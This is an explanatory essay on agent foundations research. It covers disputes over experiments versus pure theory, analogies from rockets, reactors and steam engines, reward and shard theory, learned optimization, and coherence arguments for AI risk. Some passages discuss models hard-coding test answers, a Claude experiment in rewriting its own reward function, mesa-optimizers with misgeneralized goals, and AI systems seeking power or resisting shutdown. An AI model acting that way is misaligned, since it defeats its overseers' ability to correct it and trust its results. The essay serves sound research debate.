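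Work on the definition continues. *Research directions in condensation*, a 2026 survey of open problems, proposes a looser condition, "almost perfect condensation", but notes that several choices in it are somewhat arbitrary. The survey's main worked example uses dice whose biases are random, and it calls for less artificial examples. It also describes a problem case, a picture of a tree in which one concept might give the tree's overall shape and another the shape of a branch. The condition works if the branch is tiny compared with the tree, because an observer can then learn the tree's shape without looking at the branch. But the two concepts are difficult to separate when the branch is large.

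Kirchner also tried the score on GPT-2 small, an early language model. A sparse autoencoder extracts candidate concepts from a network by looking for features that are mostly inactive. On the openings of children's stories, its features scored higher than those from principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, and both beat random features. But when the shared concept was which of 50 words had appeared earlier, principal component analysis scored higher, because a few yes-or-no features that are usually off record a choice among 50 poorly. So the score can compare tools for interpreting networks. Kirchner did not test Eisenstat's central claim, that two good systems will agree, but suggested doing so by training two sparse autoencoders from different random starting points and comparing their concepts.

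### Whether the method needs experiments

Altair (2025) argues in *Agent foundations* that the field is neither quite mathematics nor quite science, because it studies something in the real world almost entirely by mathematical means. Altair reads mathematics books, thinks and tries to prove theorems, and has never felt the need to run an experiment. The agents that matter do not exist yet, creating a dangerous one to study would not be worth the risk, and Altair thinks current AI models do not display the phenomenon in question. In most sciences, researchers observe something and look for the laws behind it. In Altair's view, researchers in this field already know the laws, such as the mathematics of computation and of learning algorithms, and need to work out what follows from them. Altair's example to follow is the theory of computation, which Turing developed without experiments.

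The longest critical comment on Altair's post points to two kinds of available test case: humans, who are generally intelligent and sometimes act like agents, and current AI models, which are easy to experiment on. If a theory of agency does not help explain either, the critic sees no reason to trust it about the first dangerous AI systems. Which parts of a mind's behaviour fit the description of an agent is also an empirical question, and one of the most important.

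The critic suspects that computation is unusually easy to formalize, and that the comparison assumes what the field has to show. Most elegant mathematics has never proved useful, but people remember the exceptions. Even a sound theorem may be useless if nobody knows when it applies. For instance, a proof that an algorithm runs in polynomial time does not help if the constants are so large that no real computer could finish. Logical induction faces a similar objection.

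Another commenter answered that many basic scientific concepts came from thought alone, and that most experiments also lead nowhere. The critic replied that those concepts succeeded only because scientists later tested them. A reply to the post *Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy* defends the method more directly, arguing that nobody can experiment on a superintelligence before one exists, and that probably nobody could do so safely afterwards. That is true, but it rules out only tests on a superintelligence itself. A theory meant to cover agents in general should apply to some that already exist. If it applies only above some level of intelligence, its supporters need to explain where that level is and why.

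Not all researchers in the field share Altair's position. MIRI's 2018 programme included writing software to test intuitions. In the discussion of Altair's post, one participant described their version of agent foundations as an attempt to make testable predictions about current and near-future systems, and a sceptic asked to see some of those predictions.

Fernand0's *Toward a paradigm for agent foundations*, a sequence of posts from June 2026, rejects the compromise that the field merely needs more empirical grounding. It argues that either there is a self-contained theory of agency to find, as there was for computation, or there is not. In the first case, experiments can help people apply the theory or choose which parts to pursue, but they are not part of the theory, just as building computers does not improve the theory of computability. In the second case, researchers should drop the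 framing and run experiments on whatever clearer questions replace it. One commenter objected that to help with alignment, a theory must describe present-day examples, even if it is valid without experiments. Fernand0 agreed that this would be the most satisfying outcome, but thought people might learn to understand agents that are more powerful than today's yet simpler in structure.

*Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations*, a related 2026 post, notes that people fail at the task and give up, but that critics have not shown it to be impossible. The post distinguishes several levels at which computation can be defined, from what an ideal machine could compute down to what a physical chip does. Proofs at the top level do not depend on facts about chips. Agency may have a similar top level, but nobody yet knows whether a definition that abstract would contain enough to be useful for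 alignment.

Fernand0's two cases therefore leave out the problem researchers face, which is that they do not know which case they are in. In one of Fernand0's own comparisons, someone in the early 1800s looks for a single theory of blueness to cover both lapis lazuli and the sky. Those blues have different physical causes, which scientists learned by studying the stone and the sky. Experiments on people and language models could similarly help show whether agency is one subject or several.

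## Historical cases of theory coming before or after engineering

Altair's comparison of agent foundations with the theory of computation is one of many historical analogies in this dispute. People who want theory first tend to cite computers, nuclear reactors and Moon rockets, while people who expect safety to come from building and testing cite steam engines and aeroplanes. Both sides argue that AI resembles some past technology, and that theory therefore does or does not have to come first for AI, as it did or did not for that technology. Historical records can show what happened with the past technology, but not whether AI resembles it.

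### The rocket analogy

The best-known of these analogies is *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), a fictional dialogue that MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote for the institute's website. It is set in a world with aircraft but without calculus or Newton's mechanics. Beth, who works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, worries that a rocket pointed at the Moon will not get there. Alfonso, a sceptic, thinks a pilot can simply keep the Moon in view and steer. He cannot see why Beth's colleagues study how an imaginary cannon on a perfectly round, airless Earth could fire a ball that circles the planet forever.

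Newton's mechanics answers the cannon question in one line. The ball keeps circling if gravity supplies exactly the acceleration that a circular path requires:

$$\frac{v^2}{R}=g,\qquad v=\sqrt{gR}\approx 7.9\ \text{km/s}$$

Here $v$ is the ball's speed, $R$ is the Earth's radius and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity at its surface. No cannon can fire that fast, but satellites in low orbit travel at nearly this speed.

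Beth does not propose to build the cannon. She is alarmed that nobody can solve the cannonball problem, because anyone able to plan a Moon landing would find it easy. Exact toy problems also let people prove each other wrong, whereas someone with a vague design can always reply that their rocket won't do what a critic describes. Beth gives plausible but vague plans roughly a 0% chance of success, and a plan that seems completely solid perhaps 85% in the best conditions. The cannonball problem stands for MIRI's work on "tiling agents", which build successors that share their goals.

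The dialogue is a good answer to the complaint that toy problems look nothing like real systems. It is weaker as evidence about AI, because readers already know that Newton was right. Beth doesn't know this, and she admits that the cannonball may turn out to be unimportant. Someone in 1596 could have made her speech in defence of Johannes Kepler's early theory of the planets, which was exact and elegant but wrongly explained the spacing of their orbits by nesting the five regular solids inside one another.

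The story also assumes that steering will be limited. Beth suspects that fins will stop working at high altitude, so a pilot could adjust a good course but not rescue a bad one. If fins worked all the way to the Moon, Alfonso's plan would be much more reasonable.

### Six technologies compared

Three facts about a technology affect how much its history supports either side. If people can survive failures and learn from them, trial and error can substitute for much of the theory. If the theory grew out of earlier experiments, it came after the evidence even though it came before the device. If the theory was not about the device people built, they could not have used it to determine whether that device was safe.

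| Technology | Order of events | Could people survive failures and learn? | Did the theory rest on experiments? | Was it about the device? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored-program computer | Turing's paper 1936, machines in the late 1940s | Yes | No | No, by most of the evidence |
| Nuclear reactor | Fission explained 1939, reactor 1942 | Only with careful safeguards | Yes | Yes |
| Spaceflight | Newton 1687, rocket equation 1903, orbit 1957 | Yes, without a crew | Yes | The rocket equation was |
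| Steam engine | Newcomen 1712, Watt 1769, Carnot 1824 | Usually | Yes | Yes, in idealized form |
| Aeroplane | Wind-tunnel data 1901, powered flight 1903 | Usually, with gliders | Yes | Yes |
| Telegraph and radio | Faraday 1831, Maxwell 1865, radio waves 1887 | Yes | Yes | No |

### Computers

Turing's 1936 paper is the best example of theory without experiments. Turing was working on a problem in pure mathematics, whether a mechanical method could decide which statements of logic are provable. He imagined a machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, basing its definition on how a human clerk calculates with pencil and paper. He showed that one "universal" machine could imitate all the others by reading their descriptions. He also showed that no machine can determine from an arbitrary machine's description whether that machine will get stuck, and used this to prove that no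 mechanical method can decide provability.

Historians disagree about how much Turing's 1936 theory helped engineers. The University of Auckland's *Alan Turing* describes British and American groups in 1945 as setting out to build a universal Turing machine in hardware. *Turing's Pre-War Analog Computers* argues instead that the 1936 machines were purely mathematical and did not lead directly to the computers of the 1940s. It cites a note that Turing apparently drafted in 1945. In it, he explained that the 1936 arrangement would not make a practical machine, mainly because the time needed to reach an item on a tape grows with the amount stored.

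Teams at Harvard, Bell Labs and the University of Pennsylvania had started building automatic computers without knowing of Turing's work. John von Neumann knew of it and explained it in lectures in 1945, but did not mention it in the design report that inspired the first generation of modern computers. The evidence therefore suggests that Turing's theory explained what computers can and cannot do, but that engineers could have built them without it. A theory of agents might be just as deep and still be unnecessary for building agents. This case offers little evidence about safety, because a faulty early computer usually just gave a wrong answer.

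### Reactors

Altair also notes in *Agent foundations* that nuclear physicists got the first reactions and detonations mostly right on the first try. Their theory contained many measured values. Leo Szilard thought of a neutron chain reaction in 1933, but did not know which element could sustain one. The answer came from the work of chemists in Berlin, who found in 1938 that bombarding uranium with neutrons produced barium.

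The crucial quantity was the reproduction factor $k$, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. A reaction dies out if $k$ is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982), physicists did not know beforehand whether they could get $k$ above 1. They began measuring it in July 1941. They built thirty experimental "piles" of uranium and graphite, all too small to sustain a chain reaction, before completing the Chicago reactor, which achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction on 2 December 1942.

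They also took measurements as the Chicago pile grew. The U.S. Government's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official 1945 history, explains how they forecast the critical point. Let $A$ be the neutron activity at the centre and $R$ the pile's effective radius. If $k$ were exactly 1 for an endlessly large pile of the same materials, $A$ would grow in proportion to $R^2$ and the ratio $R^2/A$ would stay constant. With better materials, $A$ heads towards infinity as the pile approaches its critical size, so

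$$\frac{R^2}{A}\to 0$$

The team plotted this ratio against the number of layers and extended the line to zero to predict the layer at which the pile would become critical. The measurements mattered because the pile became critical at only three quarters of the height given by the most cautious estimates.

Enrico Fermi's team also prepared for the theory to be wrong. One safety rod worked automatically, a man with an axe stood ready to cut the rope that held another, and three more men waited above the pile with a neutron-absorbing solution. The reaction grew slowly because a small share of the neutrons emerge late. With a control rod one centimetre beyond the critical position, the reaction took about four hours to double.

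The first full-size reactor, at Hanford in Washington State, unexpectedly began to shut itself down within hours of starting in September 1944, because xenon-135, a product of fission, was absorbing its neutrons. *Notes on Hanford reactor start up*, a participant's letter in Physics Today, recalls that nobody could have observed the effect at earlier, lower power levels. The physicist John Wheeler had warned that a fission product might absorb neutrons in this way, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *How B Reactor Worked And Its Mysterious Failure*, but the engineers' one-third margin of spare capacity saved the reactor. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* records that some scientists had complained of excessive caution.

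Bomb designers later made a worse mistake when they underestimated how much one isotope of lithium would contribute to the yield of the 1954 Castle Bravo test. The bomb released the energy of 15 megatons of TNT instead of the expected 6.

### Spaceflight

In the real history behind Yudkowsky's dialogue, Newton published the necessary mechanics in 1687, drawing on Kepler's later laws and therefore on decades of astronomical observations. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published the rocket equation in 1903:

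$$\Delta v=v_e\ln\frac{m_0}{m_1}$$

The gain in speed, $\Delta v$, depends on the exhaust speed, $v_e$, and on the rocket's mass before and after it burns its fuel, $m_0$ and $m_1$. To gain 7.9 km/s with exhaust that leaves at 3 km/s, a rocket must start out about 14 times as heavy as it ends up, even ignoring air resistance and gravity. Designers could therefore see, long before Sputnik reached orbit in 1957, why they needed fast exhaust and why dropping empty tanks on the way up would help.

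Theory was not enough, however. *An extended rocket alignment analogy* points out that many of the other problems were at least as hard. The F-1 engine, which powered the first stage of the American Moon rocket, suffered from unstable combustion. The Aircraft Engine Historical Society's *U.S. Manned Rocket Propulsion Evolution* reports that the engine's maker, Rocketdyne, ran 2,000 tests on 210 designs for the part that sprays propellant into the engine. The engineers also set off small bombs inside running engines to see whether the combustion would become stable again.

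Soviet rocket builders had all the mathematics Beth was looking for, but their probe Luna 1 still missed the Moon by about 6,000 kilometres in January 1959. Luna 2 hit it eight months later.

### Steam engines

Steam engines are the standard example of engineering coming before theory. Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of an English coal mine in 1712. While repairing a model of a Newcomen engine in the 1760s, James Watt found that it wasted much of its steam reheating the cylinder on every stroke. He added a separate condenser so that the cylinder could stay hot.

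Sadi Carnot's theory came only in 1824. Carnot asked how much work any engine could possibly get from a given amount of heat, and found that the limit depends only on the temperatures between which the heat flows. In modern form, the largest fraction of the heat that an engine can turn into work is

$$\eta_{\max}=1-\frac{T_c}{T_h}$$

where $T_h$ and $T_c$ are the hot and cold temperatures measured from absolute zero. With steam at 100 °C and a condenser at 20 °C, no design can exceed about 21%.

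Carnot reached this result while wrongly believing that heat is an indestructible fluid, and it took decades to influence new designs. In the 1890s Rudolf Diesel tried to build an engine close to Carnot's ideal. He had to compromise to make it run, but it was still more efficient than the steam engines of the day. Meanwhile, boiler explosions killed many people, but engineers could study the wreckage and build stronger boilers. Someone who compares neural networks with steam engines can reasonably expect a good theory to arrive late, but is also assuming that AI failures will be limited, as boiler explosions were.

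### Aeroplanes and radio

The Wright brothers started with an equation and found that one of its numbers was wrong. Designers calculated a wing's lift as

$$L=kSV^2C_L$$

where $S$ is the wing's area, $V$ is the airspeed, $C_L$ depends on the wing's shape and angle, and $k$ is a constant for air. The brothers' 1901 glider produced far less lift than they had calculated. From their own measurements they concluded that $k$ was about 0.0033, not the accepted 0.005, which meant that the old value overstated lift by about half. They then built a small wind tunnel and tried out some 200 miniature wings. Their powered flight in December 1903 depended on these data, and not on the mathematical explanation of lift that Martin Kutta and Nikolai Joukowski were developing in the same decade. Gliders usually let experimenters fail cheaply, though a glider crash had killed the pioneer Otto Lilienthal in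 1896.

James Clerk Maxwell's equations, Nate Soares's example of deconfusion in physics, also grew out of experiments. Michael Faraday had experimented for years, and in 1831 he discovered that a changing magnetic field produces a current. Maxwell published his equations in 1865, when people had been sending telegraph messages for decades, so his theory came too late to guide the telegraph's invention. It came early enough to suggest radio, though, because it predicted electromagnetic waves. Heinrich Hertz produced these waves in 1887, and radio followed within about ten years.

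### The selection effect

Lists of cases in which theory came before engineering leave out the theories that failed. The anonymous critic who commented on *Agent foundations* calls this a selection effect. In 1867, for example, William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed that atoms were knotted vortices in an invisible fluid called the ether. Peter Tait began classifying knots in the hope of explaining the chemical elements. Physicists later gave up both the vortex atoms and the ether, and people don't cite the episode as a reason to put theory first.

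The critic thinks physics is an unrepresentative example, and quotes the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Ngo had argued that the motion of the planets is fairly easy to formalize, whereas sociologists studying happiness or investors studying start-ups make progress by trying things. In the same discussion, Ngo said he had changed his mind dramatically and now thinks researchers should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics.

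Another commenter, aysja, replied that success rates don't measure how valuable the successes are. Suppose one theoretical programme in a hundred succeeds and is worth 1,000 units, while one experimental project in ten succeeds and is worth 1 unit. The expected values are then 10 units per theoretical programme and 0.1 per experimental project. aysja believes concepts reached by thought alone account for a very large share of scientific progress.

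aysja is right that a low success rate does not settle the matter, but nobody knows the real numbers for agent foundations. The critic also pointed to a difference in how failures come to light. An experimenter's bad idea fails a test, whereas a theorist who cannot think of a relevant experiment has no way to discover that the theory is one of the 99 that don't work. Altair answered that there was nothing to test yet. After more than three years the work had not produced a theory that makes strong claims, which might take a few years more, and Altair planned to look for concrete applications once it did.

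### What follows for AI

These six technologies show that a theory can be ready before a device and greatly help its builders, and that people can also build powerful devices without a theory. But we cannot estimate the probability that AI needs theory first from six hand-picked cases.

These cases also count against relying on thought alone for the safety of a physical machine. The reactor and rocket builders worked from theories based on measurements, and they kept measuring as they built. Turing didn't need experiments because logic could answer his question. Logic may also be able to answer some questions about agents in general. Whether a particular trained network is safe is more like Fermi's reactor problem, because the answer depends on facts about the network.

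Language-model agents already work, as early steam engines did, before anyone has a good theory of them. The history of earlier technologies cannot show whether these agents' failures will stay survivable. If they will not, the Chicago pile is the most instructive case. Its builders approached a dangerous threshold safely because they could measure the right quantity in small, harmless piles and extrapolate from it. AI developers can extrapolate how a network's training loss will fall as they add data and computing power, but they have no agreed measure of how close a system is to escaping human control. A theory of agents that supplied such a measure would help in much the same way nuclear physics helped Fermi, but researchers would first have to check the measure on real systems.

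## The objection that trained networks are not ideal agents

A theory of agents can provide a measure of danger only if trained networks resemble the agents it describes. Critics doubt that it can, for several reasons. Intelligence may be too messy for a simple theory, and the reward that developers use in training may not become a network's goal. A network may have many habits and no single goal. Or the theory may assume so little about the system that nothing useful about networks follows from it.

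### Momentum or fitness

In 2018 Richard Ngo used the phrase "realism about rationality" for a mindset that he thought lay behind agent foundations. He compared intelligence with momentum and evolutionary fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity, and physicists can prove exact laws about it. Fitness matters just as much in biology, but biologists can't write a simple equation for it in terms of more basic traits, because it depends on nearly everything about an organism and its surroundings. A realist about rationality expects intelligence to be like momentum, and so finds it natural to look for one ideal decision theory. Ngo thought intelligence was more like fitness, because human and animal minds are messy, and so are neural networks.

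AIXI, the uncomputable ideal agent, did not change Ngo's mind. Physics applies to every living thing, but it isn't a simple and powerful description of biology, and he thought a brute-force theory of intelligence had the same defect.

One commenter replied that a general theory can be much simpler than a full description of any one thing it covers. The theory of planets is simpler than a full description of the Earth, so a tidy theory of intelligence is compatible with messy brains. Another pointed out that algorithms tend to get more complicated as they get better. The schoolbook method of multiplying two $n$-by-$n$ matrices takes about $n^3$ steps, and the method that reduces this to about $n^{2.8}$ is harder to describe. Both commenters could be right, in which case a tidy theory would describe ideal agents but not trained networks.

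Abram Demski, one of the researchers behind the embedded agency programme, answered that his view of the research did not depend on this. He thought rationality was probably closer to fitness, but biologists still need that concept, and they were right to want a theory that explains why animals resemble one another. A critic objected that someone who wants to know how antidepressants work should study animals that take antidepressants. The critic granted that natural selection and genetics had changed medicine, but thought this was because their mathematics makes precise predictions.

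Demski also denied that the field is mainly about perfect rationality. He said it inherited that ideal from older decision theory, and that work such as logical induction tries to reduce it to something that could physically exist. Ngo replied that this work will not achieve much if the ideal it starts from makes no sense. Fitness is a sound concept, he argued, but "perfect fitness" may not be, and the same could be true of perfect rationality. He later said the core disagreement was over how much people can learn about the AI systems they are worried about by studying the limit of arbitrarily high intelligence.

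A limit can be informative even if nothing reaches it. No steam engine reaches Carnot's maximum efficiency, but an engineer can measure how far a given engine falls short. Nobody has a comparable measure of how far a trained network is from AIXI or a logical inductor, so this answer to Ngo is incomplete.

Ngo has since come to hold something very close to the view he had criticized. In 2022, before he changed his mind, he compared intelligence to energy on AXRP's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, noting that people harnessed energy on a huge scale in the industrial revolution before anyone had a precise concept of it. More recently he has said that the principles of agency are "scale-free", so that evidence from economics, sociology and politics can improve technical work on alignment. That is a bolder hope than the one he attacked, though a theory of such principles might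 look little like one about a lone agent with a fixed utility function. His reversal is weak evidence either way, because when a reader asked for a write-up of his reasons, he could offer only something close to one.

Developers now use much the same method to train one network in mathematics, software engineering and web navigation. This shows that a single training method can be very general, but the networks it produces could still be as hard to describe as organisms are.

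### What reward does to a network

Alex Turner, who wrote his doctorate on reinforcement learning theory, made a more specific objection in 2022. He thought many people assumed that a network trained by reinforcement learning would end up with reward as its goal, but the mathematics of the training algorithm does not imply this.

Training tries to increase $J(\theta)$, the average score $R(\tau)$ over the attempts $\tau$ that a network with parameters $\theta$ makes. A policy-gradient algorithm, the kind Turner had in mind, follows the slope of this quantity:

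$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_\tau R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta P_\theta(\tau)=\sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(\tau)$$

The expression on the right is an average over the network's own attempts, so the algorithm can estimate it by letting the network try. In the simplest version, it makes this change after each attempt:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(\tau)$$

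The gradient at the end is the direction in parameter space that makes the attempt more likely, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Reward only multiplies that step. The network does not receive reward as an input, and the formula does not require the network to represent it.

Suppose a robot has a single parameter $\theta$ and puts a piece of litter in the bin with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, which is 50% at $\theta=0$. When the robot bins the litter, the gradient of the log-probability is 0.5. With a learning rate of $\alpha=1$, a reward of 1 raises the probability to about 62%, a reward of 2 raises it to about 73%, and a reward of 0 leaves it at 50%. A positive reward makes the robot more likely to bin litter, but the robot has no concept of reward and nowhere to store one, since its only parameter sets this probability.

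Turner extended this to a capable robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts litter away. Training strengthens the computations that run just before each reward, and these are mostly about litter, such as recognizing and grasping it. When the robot later becomes clever enough to understand the button, it considers pressing the button itself and judges this plan by the motives it already has. Pressing the button would turn it into a robot that presses buttons, and less litter would get put away, so it leaves the button alone. People often reason the same way about addictive drugs.

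Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will reach the policy that earns the most reward. They typically assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every situation, and a robot that did this in the real world would soon destroy itself.

The most common reply is that training selects for networks that seek reward. If completing the task and getting the reward ever require different actions during training, a network that chooses whatever it expects to be rewarded will outscore one that just does the task, and the algorithm will favour it. This pressure grows as training becomes more varied. Reaching a red door may always bring reward in a single maze, but hardly anything other than reward itself coincides with reward every time across mazes, programming and web errands.

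Whether reward is the optimization target also depends on the type of algorithm. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on a discussion forum, records the writer Gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments that would show when this is true. Turner had restricted his essay to policy-gradient methods that do not plan with an explicit model of the world. He agreed that AIXI would maximize reward, because Hutter defined it that way, but did not think training pushes real systems towards AIXI.

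Turner has since withdrawn part of his case, and now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. He had assumed that a network would acquire most of its motives before it had a concept of reward. But language models are trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins. Thoughts about reward can therefore occur early in reinforcement learning, which can strengthen them like any others.

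Turner still thinks that the cheating seen in current models mostly doesn't come from wanting reward for its own sake. A model that hard-codes the answers to a programming test has found an unintended way to score well. A model that wanted reward for its own sake would rather get the reward without doing the task than do the task without reward, and it would try to tamper with the scoring. Turner cites an Anthropic experiment that tried to get a version of Claude to rewrite its own reward function, which the model did in well under 1% of trials. He predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce a model that reliably prefers reward to finishing the task. This prediction can be tested in principle, but a model that writes "to get a higher reward, I should do X" may only be using "reward" as shorthand for doing well.

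Turner's argument implies that we cannot infer a network's utility function from the reward function used to train it. But the network may still have a utility function. A robot that cares only about litter, for example, could pursue that goal as single-mindedly as AIXI pursues reward.

### Shards and a maze

Turner and Quintin Pope went further with shard theory, a proposal about how people, and perhaps networks, come to have values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by CHAI, the Californian research centre where Turner then worked, describes a shard as an influence on decisions that is formed by past rewards and active only in certain contexts. For example, when someone sees a friend smile and finds it rewarding, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to tell a joke. Over time these grow into a "friendship" shard.

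An agent of this kind has many shards, each of which steers it towards particular plans. A baby might turn towards some juice, then towards a friendly adult, then back to the juice. An expected utility maximizer ranks outcomes the same way in every context, whereas the baby's ranking depends on what it can see.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for such context-dependent goals in a small network. Other researchers had trained it to reach a piece of cheese that was always near the top-right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The team collected about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and the corner forked, and tried to predict which one the network would go to. They used the distance from the corner to the cheese, the straight-line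 distance from the fork to the cheese, and the number of steps from the fork to the cheese. Their predictions were right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese".

The team also found that, at a layer about halfway through the network, 11 of the 128 channels tracked where the cheese was. By changing one of the 32,768 values at that layer, they could often send the network to a place they chose. When they replaced the 11 channels' values with values from a maze whose cheese was somewhere else, the most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the values came from a maze with the cheese in the same place.

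The network clearly represents the cheese and sometimes acts on it. But a single utility function that valued both the cheese and the corner, and penalized walking, would also lead to different choices in different mazes. The better evidence for shards is that straight-line distance to the cheese affected the choice even after Mini and colleagues controlled for the number of steps. Straight-line distance should make no difference to a planner that counts steps, but it might well affect a habit triggered by the sight of cheese.

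Ngo complained that shard theory is not a theory, or even a hypothesis. He thought it mostly restated what many machine learning researchers already assumed, that networks are collections of rules of thumb, and skipped the interesting question of how such rules combine into something that pursues goals. Another critic said that it starts with simple reflexes and ends with shards that negotiate like rational agents, without explaining how one becomes the other. This moves the puzzle about agents from the whole mind to its parts without solving it. Turner accepted that there was a substantial gap, and said he had burned out before getting past the introductory material. Nobody had precisely defined a shard or produced a procedure for finding one in a network.

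Shard theory is also partly compatible with the theory of ideal agents. Its supporters expect the more strategic shards to gain control over time. For example, a shard that favors health can lead a person to avoid the sweet shop, so the craving for sweets never becomes active or gets stronger. If this process goes far enough, the result could be much more like an agent with one goal.

### Learned optimization

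Long tasks may speed up that process. On AXRP, Ngo argued that a system can handle a narrow task with memorized rules of thumb, but needs a more efficient method when it faces long time horizons, many different environments or very little data. Developers now train models on long tasks, so they are selecting for this efficiency more directly than they were in 2022.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) had already considered what such selection might produce. It calls a system an optimizer if the system searches internally through possible plans, outputs or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it is not an optimizer, because only its designer searched for a way to do that. Good results alone therefore cannot establish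 that a system is an optimizer, since that depends on how the system works inside.

Hubinger and colleagues call a trained network that is itself an optimizer a mesa-optimizer, and the training process that finds it the base optimizer. Each has its own objective. Suppose the base objective gives a reward of 1 for reaching a door, and every door in training is red. A network that searches for routes to doors and one that searches for routes to red things will get identical scores. In a building with blue doors and red furniture, the second network will navigate just as skilfully to a chair. As an illustration only, Hubinger and colleagues compare this with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but produced people who sometimes decide not to have children.

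Some of the 2019 paper's authors told Turner that it already contained his main point about reward. The two arguments agree that reward shapes a network without fixing its goal, but they differ over what to expect instead. The paper concentrates on networks that search for ways to achieve one objective, while shard theory concentrates on networks with many partial objectives.

Learned optimization is a good reply to the claim that a trained network cannot be an agent because nobody designed it as one, but it does not show that networks become ideal agents. Hubinger and colleagues wrote that the conditions under which training finds optimizers were very poorly understood. They also assumed that a network which searches will have a coherent objective, which critics dispute. In a footnote, they called this assumption reasonable but said it was unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient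 for coherence.

Some evidence from language models supports the critics. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same question many times and divided their errors into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

Bias is error that recurs on every attempt, and variance is error that changes from one attempt to the next. A model's "error-incoherence" is the share of its error that comes from variance. On science questions, programming tasks and safety questions, this share rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions need more reasoning, which could explain the pattern, but even on the same question, longer attempts were more incoherent than shorter ones, though about as accurate. In one family of models, the larger ones were more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on the hardest, though the trend on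 the hardest questions was noisy.

Variance can make up a larger share of a model's error even as the model becomes less random overall. If its error falls from 0.40 to 0.10 while the variance within it falls from 0.10 to 0.06, its incoherence rises from 25% to 60%. Bias here means a consistent departure from the correct answer, which is different from having a goal. A model with a stable goal could still make scattered mistakes about how to reach it. Hägele and colleagues also found that larger reasoning budgets and combining several attempts reduced incoherence. Their results do count against the expectation that training on longer tasks will automatically make a network consistently pursue one objective. They tested models from 2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, which newer systems have since overtaken.

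### Assuming too little

A 2023 forum post made a more practical objection. Researchers who want to align future AI have to assume something about it. The more they assume, the more they can prove or measure, but the less likely their results are to apply to the systems that matter. The post argued that agent foundations had produced too few results because it assumes only that future systems will be agents of some kind.

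One proposal is to assume that future systems will be neural networks and study the general laws of how networks learn. Like agent foundations, this "science of deep learning" is meant to address the worry that safety methods found by trial and error will fail on more capable systems. One of its hypotheses is that networks learn a long series of separate skills, roughly in order of usefulness. If that is true, training is unlikely to produce a small, simple core of intelligence late on that transforms a network's abilities, because the network would have learned something so simple and useful early. In another line of work, researchers trained an image-recognition network, removed most of its connections, reset the remaining ones to their starting values and trained it again. It did about as well as the original at a fifth of the size. The proposal also includes singular learning theory,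 a statistical theory of models such as neural networks, which might help predict which of several generalizations a network will adopt.

The author acknowledged that these findings were still open to dispute, but experiments could confirm or refute them. The programme also directly addresses the red-door problem, which arises because training selects networks by their behaviour. A theory limited to what an agent should want provides no method for getting that goal into a network. The author accepted that the science of deep learning, in turn, could not determine what an ideal utility function would be.

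One commenter guessed that an agent foundations researcher would say human values have to survive both the arrival of networks smarter than people and whatever those networks build next. Those networks might build a hand-coded search program, a network with a different learning rule, or thousands of simulated people wired together. Laws about gradient descent would not cover most of these.

In a separate discussion, a defender of agent foundations answered the complaint that its models assume infinite computing power by noting that machine learning theory does this too. One standard result is that a sufficiently large network can approximate any function in a very broad class to any desired accuracy, with no limit on how large the network must be. Machine learning researchers also routinely draw a sharp line between the agent and its environment, and agent foundations researchers are among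 the few who have tried to do without it.

This is a fair answer to anyone who rejects all idealizations. But the approximation result guarantees only that suitable parameters exist, not that training will find them. Researchers learn what training finds by running it on finite networks. Theories of ideal agents need a similar empirical step before they can support claims about a particular system.

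The bet on neural networks has held up since 2023. However, developers now deploy language-model agents, and laws about how one network learns cover only part of such a system. The embedded agency agenda already included the questions of how an agent should delegate to others and how it can keep its parts from working against one another, but its answers so far concern idealized agents. The commenter's point about successors will also matter more if networks start to design AI systems that are not networks.

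## Coherence and power-seeking theorems in the case for AI risk

If every sufficiently capable system had to behave like an expected utility maximizer, it would matter much less how developers train it. One well-known argument for AI risk relies on a claim of this kind. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), sets it out roughly as follows:

1. Coherence theorems show that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it acts as if it maximizes expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another available one is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.
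2. Sufficiently advanced AI will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. Sufficiently advanced AI will therefore act as if it maximizes expected utility.

Writers often add that such a system will pursue goals, acquire power and resources, and resist shutdown. Critics dispute both the argument and these added claims. Some also think that picturing AI as a utility maximizer led researchers to work on the wrong problems.

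### The theorem and the money pump

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the standard theorem about expected utility in the 1940s. It concerns preferences over lotteries, which assign a probability to each possible outcome. Let $X\succeq Y$ mean that the agent likes lottery $X$ at least as much as $Y$, and $X\succ Y$ that it likes $X$ strictly more. The theorem has four axioms:

- Completeness requires that for any two lotteries, $X\succeq Y$ or $Y\succeq X$.
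- Transitivity requires that if $X\succeq Y$ and $Y\succeq Z$, then $X\succeq Z$.
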